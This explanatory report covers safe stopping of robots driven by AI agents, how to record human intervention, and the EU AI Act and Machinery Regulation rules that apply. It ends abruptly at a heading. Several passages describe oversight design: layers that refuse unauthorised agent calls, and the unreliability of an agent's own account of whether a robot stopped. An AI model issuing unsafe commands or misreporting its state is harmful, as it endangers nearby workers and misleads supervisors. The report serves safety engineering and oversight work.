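# Stopping robots run by AI agents safely, and recording human intervention

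## How an AI agent moves a robot, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a model-based system that plans and issues commands towards a goal without a person directing each step. When those commands reach motors, the agent is running a robot. Such robots are still uncommon. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most robots now at work as single-purpose industrial units, around 5 million of them, which repeat one job such as spray-painting cars. An engineer can fence off a machine whose path never changes, but a robot that works out its own steps in a space it shares with people needs a dependable way to halt. It also needs a record of what happened if others are later to rely on the fact that a person halted it. European Union law on AI and on machinery bears on both the halt and the record, and machinery safety standards set out how engineers build and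 test the stopping mechanism.

A log entry of "paused by operator" doesn't prove that the robot stopped, or that stopping made it safe, although people often take it that way. The reason lies in how a command travels from the agent to the wheels.

One example is a warehouse robot that carries plastic totes from shelves to packing benches. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and it drives at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace. A language-model agent on a cloud server assigns its tasks. A safety scanner low on the front of the base uses a laser to measure the distance to nearby objects and switches its output when something enters a set zone. The robot's body has a red emergency stop button. The supervisor, the person who is responsible for watching over the robot and can stop it, works in another building. The supervisor follows several such robots on video and uses screen controls to approve a plan,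 pause a robot or drive it by hand.

### From a sentence to a turning wheel

Suppose a packer types a request for the tote in bay 14. The agent answers in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card of a current planning model, lists text as the model's only output. Text can't move a robot by itself, so developers give the agent tools, which are named functions that other software runs whenever the agent writes a call to one.

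In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Google's general-purpose model Argon had to make a small robotic arm set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside. The paper lists functions offered in the prompt, such as "look_at", "grasp", "place", "goto" and "move_by". Most took coordinates and some took a speed. Argon wrote a call, the arm moved, the wrist camera sent back a new picture, and Argon wrote the next call. Argon was instructed to look again and recover after a failed grasp. It could choose between a coarse approach, with two to four calls for the whole job, and a fine one, with eight to twenty. With fewer calls, a person has fewer chances to interrupt between them, and the movements are longer.

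The model writes the speed in such a call, so the speed is only a request. The warehouse robot's 1.0 m/s is a limit only if a lower layer enforces it when the model writes a larger number.

The robot software sits below the tools and runs on the robot's own computer. It holds the map, estimates the robot's position and plans a path round the shelving. Many times a second, the motion controller uses that path to work out how fast each wheel and arm joint should turn, compares the result with the measured speed and corrects the difference. The drives, the power electronics between the battery and motors, convert the target speeds into current. Brakes hold the wheels and joints when the current is off. At each lower level, commands arrive more often and carry less context. A drive, for example, receives a target speed that doesn't indicate whether a person is standing in the way.

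The safety controller sits beside this chain. It is control hardware and software, separate from the task software, that carries out the robot's safety functions. A safety function is a machine function meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as stopping when a person comes near. On the warehouse robot, the scanner and the emergency stop button connect to the safety controller, which connects to the drives and brakes. When something enters the scanner's zone, the safety controller stops the wheels and removes the drives' ability to power the motors, without needing to exchange messages with the cloud. The agent can keep writing "goto" calls and the robot software can keep planning paths, but the motors have no current to carry them out. This is a protective stop, meaning a stop that a safety function starts automatically.

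One reason for this separation is that even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. Rachman and colleagues give the example of an AI-controlled machine that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them will be mistakes. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, therefore calls for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Google DeepMind gives similar advice in another model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which recommends a reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The robot's builder has to supply those mechanisms.

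More software could do part of this job. In one of Rao's examples, two further agents check a four-legged robot's foot and hand positions before it steps on the pedal of a bin and drops a can inside. Such checks catch slips, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, warn that a checker with the same misleading information as the agent it checks is not an external verifier.

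A stricter design puts fixed rules between the agent and its skills. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a layer that allows or refuses each call, watches its execution, manages recovery and lets a person override the agent. In 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during a task, the rate at which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%. Such a layer is worth installing, but the robot still needs the scanner because the layer did not stop every unsafe action.

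### Agents that choose tasks, and models that output movements

The warehouse agent chooses tasks and leaves the movements to other systems. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google launched on 30 July 2026, is a current example of such an agent. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare navigation functions or other models as its tools and stream video, audio or text to it. The model then calls the tools in order and tracks the task's progress. In one demonstration it directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. Google's programming guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, says that developers reach the model through an online interface. A robot that depends on the model therefore also depends on a network connection.

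A vision-language-action model, or VLA, works lower in the chain. It takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a current VLA on 10 November. According to Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it can control anything from a tabletop arm to a whole humanoid, including the fingers. The On-Device 2 card, which covers a smaller VLA, lists the outputs as robot actions in numerical values, so a person could read little of them.

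The two kinds often work together. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes ER 2 planning a job of several minutes and hundreds of decisions while a VLA carries out the motions. Zhu and Cai point out that a VLA may turn the current instruction and image into a short sequence of motor actions without keeping track of the larger goal or deciding when the work should stop. They want testers to report which layer they evaluated. The warehouse robot's builder could use a VLA as the arm's grasping skill, but Google DeepMind evaluated On-Device 2 mainly on standing two-armed manipulation and puts the risks of mobile platforms outside the card's scope, so a good result at a bench would not carry over to an arm on a moving base.

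A supervisor can read a command such as "goto bay 14" and refuse it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs a stream of joint values, which nobody can vet as it goes by. A person can approve the instruction that starts the VLA, but after that can only interrupt it.

ER 2 can also halt a robot by itself. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. Parada's announcement of Gemini Robotics 2 calls this a safe stop and links it to the standards for robots that work alongside people. That term could mislead, because the ER 2 card forbids safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about the earlier version 1.5, also describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

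The route the stop takes explains how these statements fit together. The model writes a tool call, which goes down the same chain as every other command, so the stop works only if the camera, the model, the tool and the robot software all work, and in the warehouse the network too. This is a software stop, meaning a halt requested through the agent, its tools or ordinary control software, with no rated safety function behind it. It can still be useful, because a model that watches video might notice someone leaning over from a ladder, above the level at which a floor-height scanner measures. Timing is a weakness, though. When Hansen and Xu tested how precisely ER 2 could identify when an event happened in a video, its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. The warehouse robot covers almost a metre in that time, although the test did not measure reaction to people.

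### Where a person can act

A person can enter the chain at five places, and each relies on different equipment.

| What the person does | Where it enters | What must work for it to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects a plan | Between the agent and its tools | The software gate that holds back calls until the answer comes |
| Pauses the robot | The agent, its tools or the robot software | The network, the robot software, the motion controller |
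| Takes over by remote control | The robot software or the motion controller | The network and video link, the layers below, the person's own reactions |
| Presses the emergency stop | The safety controller | The button and its wiring, the safety controller, the drives and brakes |
| Cuts the power | The supply to the drives | The switch and the brakes |

Approval lets a person block a step before the robot moves, but rejecting the next step does not stop the one under way. It also matters who decides when approval is needed. Parada describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures, among other things, whether an agent asks for human help when it is uncertain. An agent can pass that test and still fail to ask when it is confident but wrong. A gate that always holds certain calls for approval, such as any movement of the arm near a packing bench, avoids this problem.

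Pausing from the supervisor's screen is a software stop, so its effect depends on the code. It may halt the wheels, or it may only keep the agent from issuing new calls while the base finishes the last one.

A person who takes over a robot often does not fully replace the AI agent. Google's engineers tested ER 2 with a human operator moving the robot remotely while the model continued to direct the task. A reader cannot tell from a log entry of "manual control" whether the person had taken over the robot's motion or the direction of the task.

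An emergency stop is one that a person triggers through a dedicated device to avert present or impending danger. On the warehouse robot, that device is the red button, which bypasses the agent because it acts through the safety controller. A packer in the aisle can press the button on the robot, but the supervisor is in another building and has only the screen. A red icon on a screen is a software stop unless the builder has connected it to a rated safety function.

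The aim of a stop is to reach a safe state, in which the hazard at hand from the robot and its load is acceptably low. Cutting the power may be the most certain way to stop the wheels, but it does not always make the robot safe. Gemini Robotics 2.5 actively balances a humanoid's centre of gravity, and a humanoid that loses power while balancing can fall on someone. The warehouse robot will not fall over, but if its gripper holds totes by suction, it will drop the tote when the pump stops.

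### Able to intervene, did intervene, became safe

It takes separate evidence to show that a person was able to intervene, that a person did intervene, and that the robot became safe as a result. Readers tend to infer all three from a supervisor's log entry such as "pause sent, robot stopped".

A supervisor's ability to step in depends on the system's design and the circumstances. The supervisor needs a control that reaches the robot, a current view of the aisle and enough time to act. Zhu and Cai identify the usual mistake as treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. If the video froze ten seconds earlier, the supervisor could not control the robot effectively, even with the button available.

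Software can establish fairly well whether someone intervened by recording the time, the person's identity and the control they used. That record does not include what the robot did next.

The claim that the robot became safe as a result concerns both the robot's physical state and what caused it, and it can be false even when the other two claims are true. When a packer steps out from behind the shelving, for example, the scanner may trip and the safety controller halt the base half a second before the supervisor's pause arrives. The log is accurate, but the pause did nothing to stop the robot. In another case, the pause arrives first and the agent acknowledges it and makes no more calls, but the base keeps moving at 1.0 m/s to complete the "goto" it already had. In a third, the wheels stop in time, but the arm is left holding a heavy tote over the packer's head.

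The agent's own account is not enough to establish which of these happened. In Hansen and Xu's tests, ER 2 placed video frames in the right one of five bands of task progress 57.4% of the time, more often than the competing models they tried. Judging whether a robot has stopped is easier, but a sensor should do it. Zhu and Cai call for hardware that agents operate to have emergency stops independent of the model, and append-only records (entries can be added but not changed) that link the high-level intent to the low-level commands.

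An intervention record is the stored data showing that a person acted on the robot, when, by what means and with what physical result, so it must include more than the commands. For the warehouse robot, it must include the supervisor's click, the measured wheel speed, the state of the arm and its load, and the safety controller's signals. The clocks used to timestamp these data must agree closely enough to show which event came first.

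## Working out which EU rules apply, and from when

The EU rules that cover a robot determine how much of this stopping and recording the law requires. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use and the harm they could do. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers the whole machine, including its software. The AI Act's strictest product duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, so a builder has to find out whether any AI in the robot is high-risk.

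For robots, the consequences of belonging to it changed in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and here called the 2026 amendment, changed parts of both laws and postponed the high-risk duties. The original start dates, 2 August 2026 and, for AI inside products, 2 August 2027, no longer apply, though many web pages still give the first.

### From the robot to its legal class

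An AI system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use people make of it. Three questions cover both routes:

1. Is the AI a safety component of the robot, or a regulated product in its own right?
2. Does product law require a third party to assess that product before sale?
3. Does Annex III of the AI Act list the AI's use?

If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, the AI is high-risk under Article 6(1). A yes to question 3 alone makes it high-risk under Article 6(2), unless a narrow exemption applies. In a note for robot makers from the law firm Taylor Wessing, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise documenting the answers early, especially where an assistance function borders on safety-critical control.

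Article 3(14), as amended, sets two alternative tests for whether an AI system is a **safety component**. Under the purpose test, it is one if its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Under the failure test, it is one if its failure or malfunction endangers people and property.

The 2026 amendment also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back any AI whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A builder therefore has to examine what happens when the agent fails or malfunctions, even if it only automates work.

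The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, illustrate the difference with household gas appliances. AI that tunes combustion for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that an error could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because an error would leave the house cold or increase the bill. The draft predates the amendment and quotes the older definition, which already contained both tests. It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

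**Third-party assessment.** Makers of most machines check conformity themselves, through a procedure called internal production control. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For the six categories in Part A, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) must take part. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

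Part B is longer and includes logic units for safety functions, such as a typical safety controller, and devices that detect people. Makers may still assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

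Whether Part B counts as "third-party assessment" under the AI Act is debatable. A European Parliament summary of the Machinery Regulation describes such assessment as compulsory only for Part A. The Commission's draft counts both parts, on the ground that self-assessment under mandatory standards is equivalent scrutiny. The 2026 amendment gives the Commission's reading some indirect support. Its new wording for Article 43(3) implies that a product can contain high-risk AI while its maker chooses self-assessment under harmonised standards. That wording applies to other product laws, not machinery, but a builder would still be unwise to plan on only Part A counting.

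**Listed uses.** Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems by what they are used for, regardless of the machine they are part of. The list includes uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. A robot's agent can fall under Annex III even if it doesn't control any motors.

### What the 2026 amendment did to machinery

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under Section A laws, but they apply to makers of products under Section B laws only through those product laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

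Under the new Article 2(2), only a few AI Act articles still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery: Article 6(1), on classification; Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions; and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, where developers test under an authority's supervision, apply only to the extent that machinery law incorporates the high-risk requirements. The maker therefore classifies the AI under the AI Act, then checks the Machinery Regulation for the requirements that apply.

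At present little AI-specific law follows, because the Commission has yet to write it. The amendment obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules made under a power that Parliament and the Council have granted. These must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, the annex with the machine's health and safety requirements (not to be confused with Annex III of the AI Act, the list of uses). The additions must reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

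- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- Article 17, on the maker's quality management system
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs
- Article 72, on monitoring the product after sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. No draft appears to be public as of early December 2026. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by two more, so the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the date. Makers would then have only a few months with the final text.

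Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Under the amendment, a system that follows them is presumed to conform to the Machinery Regulation's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". The Commission has yet to add most of those requirements, so for now the presumption covers little.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission has released four draft chapters of its guide to the Machinery Regulation, including one on cybersecurity and the safety of control systems, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a status page that the compliance-software company updated on 11 November 2026. By then, the editors had not agreed the text on AI safety functions or finished the notes on autonomous mobile machines, the two topics on which a builder of the warehouse robot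 most needs guidance.

### Which date matters for which robot

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendment |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices; also the deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

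The two laws apply differently to existing designs. Machinery law applies to each unit separately. If the builder designed the warehouse robot in 2025 but first sells a particular unit in February 2027, that unit must meet the Machinery Regulation. A dealer may still resell a unit that its maker lawfully put on the market under the old Directive before 20 January 2027.

The AI Act applies its cutoff date by type and model of system. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the 2026 amendment lets it keep selling identical units without the new duties until the design changes significantly. This exemption could be short-lived for a language-model agent, because builders often replace the underlying model and the amendment does not settle whether that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must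 comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

### Four robots

In a warehouse robot with a conventional safety controller, the laser scanner and the controller contain no AI, so neither can be a high-risk AI system. Makers who sell these parts as separate products follow the rules for products listed in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I. The robot as a whole fits none of the listed categories, so its builder follows internal production control, which does not involve a notified body. The builder assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. From 20 January 2027 that work must follow the Regulation, including its requirements on stopping. A warehouse company that builds such a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties.

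The language-model agent is the hardest part of the robot to classify. Even if it is not high-risk, the AI Act's general rules apply to it. For example, Article 4 requires AI providers and organisations that use AI to take measures to help their staff understand AI.

Suppose the builder of the same robot replaces the scanner with cameras and a neural network that recognises people and triggers the stop. The network has a safety purpose, so it is a safety component. The Commission's draft uses nearly the same example, a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or slows the machine.

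Whether the detector needs a notified body depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the Machinery Regulation does not define. A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly falls under Part A. Most networks, however, have their parameters fixed after training, before they are shipped, and on the ordinary meaning of the words, such a network does not evolve. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (Intertek, 2025) argues that the Regulation's application depends on what a system is capable of as well as when it learns, and concludes that a pre-trained model which adapts during operation may be covered. Intertek is a testing company that sells assessment services, so it has an interest in this wider reading, but the Regulation's text does not rule it out.

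If a fixed network falls outside Part A, its status may depend on who made it. A detector that a supplier sells separately is a device for detecting people, so it falls under Part B, and on the Commission's reading that makes it high-risk. A builder who trains the same network in-house and never sells it separately can argue from the literal text that Part B doesn't apply, because the Regulation defines a safety component as something its maker places on the market independently. It would be odd for identical software to be classed differently, and the Commission's guide may remove the difference. Until then, the builder should get a notified body's written view before freezing the design.

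The first date that matters for this robot is 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation's requirement for a notified body starts to apply. That requirement does not depend on the AI Act, whose Article 6(1) applies only from 2 August 2028.

**A surgical robot.** Medical devices remain in Section A. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires third-party assessment by a notified body for all but the lowest-risk devices, including powered surgical robots. AI that guides an instrument or limits its force is a safety component because its failure could injure the patient. The AI is therefore high-risk, and the AI Act's duties apply to it directly from 2 August 2028.

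Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, the assessment under medical-device law also covers that Act's requirements, so the manufacturer does not need a separate procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the AI Act's duties can be limited because a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The Machinery Regulation has a small role here because, under its Article 9, it does not apply to risks that more specific EU law covers.

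Suppose the warehouse agent sends robots to shelves and also decides which packer handles each order. Annex III of the AI Act covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. This probably excludes an agent that sends each order to the nearest free bench, but it includes one that gives the heavy orders to whoever packed fastest last week.

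Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system. The exemption never covers AI that profiles people, and ranking packers by speed is profiling.

This agent is high-risk because of its use, so moving machinery to Section B does not reduce the builder's duties under the AI Act. Article 2(2) limits the Act only for AI that is high-risk because of a product. The duties for high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for products. The provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can require a notified body. The employer also has duties, including telling workers and their representatives about the system before it goes into use.

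A warehouse can also get into this position by accident. If a supervisor adds a prompt instruction to rank packers by speed, the company has changed the purpose of a general-purpose system and may become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The 2026 amendment obliges the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless that provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A builder should therefore read the model supplier's terms before giving the agent any influence over people's work.

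### A task planner whose mistakes could hurt someone

The builder intends the warehouse agent to plan tasks, which is automation, so the agent does not meet the purpose test. Whether it is a safety component therefore depends on the failure test.

The Commission's draft partly clarifies that test. Failure includes wrong outputs, late outputs and performance that drifts over time, and the chance of it must be more than theoretical. Endangerment means an increase in hazard, for instance because the AI puts the machine into an unsafe state, keeps it there or prevents a protective response. The Commission points to the system's architecture and failure modes as evidence.

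Suppose the agent writes a "goto" call at 3 m/s along an aisle where a packer is standing. If the safety controller caps the speed at 1.0 m/s and the scanner stops the wheels in time, the bad command only causes a delay of a few seconds. Then suppose the agent tells the arm to swing a heavy tote over a bench while the packer is leaning across it. The scanner measures at floor height and no safety function limits the arm, so the mistake could injure the packer. The outcomes differ because the safety controller covers the first hazard but not the second. The builder has to check each hazard separately, because the agent is a safety component if preventing even one of them depends on the agent being right.

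This reasoning assumes that the builder may count the safety controller when judging the agent. The draft supports this assumption, since under it failure is assessed "in the product context" and the gas appliance's status depends on how the product is designed. The draft also lists lane assistance in cars as a possible safety component, although a driver is there to correct it, which seems to count against this assumption. But a driver's attention is far less dependable than a tested safety function, so the example does not show that the Commission would ignore a safety controller.

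An agent that fails this examination because it could injure a packer can be a safety component without being a high-risk AI system. Article 6(1) also requires that the product need third-party assessment, and a planner does not bring the robot into Part A, which covers machine learning that ensures safety functions. If the agent is not high-risk, the requirements due by August 2028 would not apply to it either, because the Commission's mandate covers only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1).

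The answer is less certain if the robot also has a self-evolving person detector. Part A lists such machinery "in respect only of those systems", which suggests that the notified body examines only the detector, not the planner. Someone could still argue that the detector makes the robot a product that needs third-party assessment, and that every AI safety component in it becomes high-risk. Neither the amendment nor the Commission's draft resolves this. The problem does not arise with a surgical robot, because the assessment covers the whole device and a planner that could injure the patient is high-risk.

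The Machinery Regulation applies to the whole machine, including a planner outside the AI Act's high-risk class. If the robot is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from foreseeable changes in the robot's behaviour. That includes the tote over the bench, whatever the agent's classification under the AI Act.

### The dispute over moving machinery

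Trade unions opposed the move. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the brake never engages. The driver and safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the amendment leaves safeguards against such failures unsettled until August 2028, and that standards cannot make up for this because they cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. They also fear that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk class.

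*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains the reasoning on the other side, which is that a manufacturer will in principle not need two assessments, one of the AI part under the AI Act and one of the whole machine under machinery law. The existing health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. EUROGIP notes, however, that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

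The unions' complaint about timing is weaker than it looks, because moving machinery to Section B did not add to the delay. The 2026 amendment postponed the date to 2 August 2028 for products in Section A as well, so the forklift driver would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed there. The current definition also does not exclude emergency braking, whose purpose is to prevent injury.

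The unions' point about certainty is stronger. Under Section A the duties would start on the set date without further action, whereas under Section B they start only if the Commission adopts the delegated acts, and will be only as strong as the text of those acts. If the Commission is late, no AI Act duties will apply in the meantime.

Another problem is that the list of provisions for transfer leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, and this gap will remain after August 2028. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to, among other things, assign competent people to oversee it and inform workers. The Machinery Regulation is addressed to manufacturers, importers and distributors, so it is poorly suited to imposing duties on employers. General workplace safety law still binds employers, but it has no equivalent duties written for AI.

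From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require some machines to keep data on safety-related decisions. The stated purpose is to let authorities check conformity on request. The Regulation gives the forklift driver and the safety representative no right to see the data.

### The United States and China

A robot sold in the EU must meet these rules wherever its maker is based, but other markets have different rules. The United States has no general federal requirement to certify a warehouse robot before sale, though the Food and Drug Administration reviews surgical robots before they reach the market. Federal workplace law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and to guard machines, and the industry relies on voluntary standards such as ANSI/A3 R15.06 for industrial robots. China regulates robots largely through national standards, some mandatory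 and some recommended, many of which follow international ones. Its main AI rules deal with online services, although its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' rights over pay, hours and rest. Neither country follows the EU in classifying an AI component according to how product law treats the machine around it.

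## What the rules require of stopping and human supervision

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets out how a machine must stop and what a person supervising it remotely may do. Its general requirements cover all machines. A later chapter on mobile machines adds to them and makes one exception to them, so the builder of the warehouse robot has to read both. The AI Act's articles on oversight concentrate on what a person must be able to understand and do, and leave the stopping mechanism almost entirely to the builder.

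### Normal, operational and emergency stops

Section 1.2.4 requires a normal stop control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop. This control must have priority over the start controls. Once the dangerous movement has ended, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned (the motors and other parts that produce movement). Each workstation also needs a control that can stop whatever is hazardous there. A packing bench within reach of the robot's arm probably counts as a workstation.

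Cutting the energy is sometimes impractical, for example when the arm pauses for two seconds between movements while holding a tote in the air. For such cases the Regulation allows an operational stop, which leaves the actuators powered as long as the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. If a joint starts to sag, the control system has to detect that and react.

The emergency stop button must be easy to see and reach, and must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger a protective movement, such as the arm backing away from a trapped hand. The button must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. It must work in every operating mode. If the robot works with a powered conveyor, the robot's stop controls must also halt the conveyor if leaving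 it running could be dangerous.

A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop the machine any sooner. The Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards "and not a substitute for them", so a builder can't replace the scanner with a second emergency stop button.

For robots on wheels, section 3.3.3 states that section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function. The rules above therefore govern the arm and gripper, while the base must slow down, stop, brake and stay put safely under every load, speed, floor surface and gradient that the builder allows for. If the builder also sells the robot for ramps and full totes, braking well when empty on flat concrete is not enough. Section 3.3.3 does not explicitly require an emergency stop button on a driverless base. But a packer whose foot is under a wheel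 won't know which section applies, so the sensible design is one button that stops both the base and the arm.

### Stop commands, power cuts and lost connections

Under section 1.2.1, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and nothing may impede its moving parts from stopping. The wording also covers stop commands that don't come from a red button. If the builder presents the supervisor's pause as a stop, letting the base finish its last "goto" first is hard to reconcile with this rule. The builder can either send the command to the motion controller, where it takes effect at once, or label the control "no new tasks".

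Under section 1.2.1, the manufacturer's risk assessment also sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. Letting an agent shrink the scanner's zone so the robot can fit down a narrow aisle would break this rule. If a protective device fails, the robot must receive a stop command. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

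Similarly, under section 1.2.6, neither losing nor regaining power or the network connection may lead to a hazardous situation. Suppose the warehouse wifi drops for forty seconds while the agent sends "goto bay 14". If the message waits in a queue and the robot carries it out on reconnecting, the robot sets off when nobody expects it to, perhaps while a packer is kneeling in front of it. Giving each command an expiry time avoids this.

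A stop command that the supervisor sends during an outage never reaches the robot, so the robot's safety can't depend on it. The section also forbids a machine from dropping what it is holding when the power or network fails, which rules out a suction gripper that lets go as soon as its pump stops.

These rules don't require a robot to stop every time the network fails. If the scanner and safety controller are on board, the robot could in principle finish its trip safely without a connection, but the rules on supervision are stricter.

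### What a remote supervisor may do

The Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as a mobile machine with a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Section 3.2.4 requires such a machine to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function lets a supervisor remotely receive information and alerts and give the machine limited orders.

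The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The pause control on the warehouse supervisor's screen fits these limits. Approving a plan that the software has held back seems to count as a start. Driving the robot by hand to finish its delivery does not fit the limits, because the supervisor may move it only to make it safe.

A builder who wants full manual driving therefore needs a separate remote-control mode. Under the Regulation, a person who guides a machine by remote control is its driver and must be able to see well enough to operate it safely. Automatic stops also apply in that mode.

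The last sentence of section 3.2.4 may burden a warehouse more. Under it, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. The Regulation does not define "active". It describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so nobody has to watch every second. But the function has to give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation and movement, and alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention, which serves little purpose if the supervisor is away. A cautious builder would count the function as active only while the link works and a supervisor has logged in and confirms at intervals that they are still there. On that reading, the warehouse can't leave the robots running overnight with the software on and nobody at the desk. A network failure would also halt the whole fleet, so the builder has to consider where the robots would stop,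 since one might block a fire exit.

The section also allows the supervisor's actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on video, and the protective devices are working. Stopping is one of those actions, so under a literal reading, a frozen video would disable the remote stop, which would conflict with the rule that nothing may impede stopping. The two rules are compatible if the robot stops by itself when the supervisor loses the view, and the screen then locks only the controls for starting and moving. The Commission's guide is still unfinished but might confirm this.

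### Safety functions that work without a person

Under section 3.3, the control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving the orders. If the supervisor clicks "start" while a packer is standing in the scanner's zone, the wheels must stay still. To prevent mix-ups, the section also requires that each remote control unit clearly identify the machine it controls, and that the machine respond only to the units meant for it. A supervisor with eight identical robots on one screen could easily pause number 5 when number 6 is in trouble.

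For remote-controlled machinery, section 3.3.3 requires devices that stop operation automatically and immediately in four situations:

- the driver loses control
- the machine receives a stop signal
- the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part
- no validation signal arrives within a set time

A validation signal is a message that the control unit repeats to show that the link is working. The fourth stop needs no action from the driver, so it is the most useful of the four when the network fails.

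An autonomous machine can work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. The risk assessment determines whether one of these measures is enough. The warehouse robot shares its aisles with packers, so it needs detection devices. Its floor-height scanner covers the base, but the builder has to find another way to protect packers from the arm.

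### What the AI Act asks for

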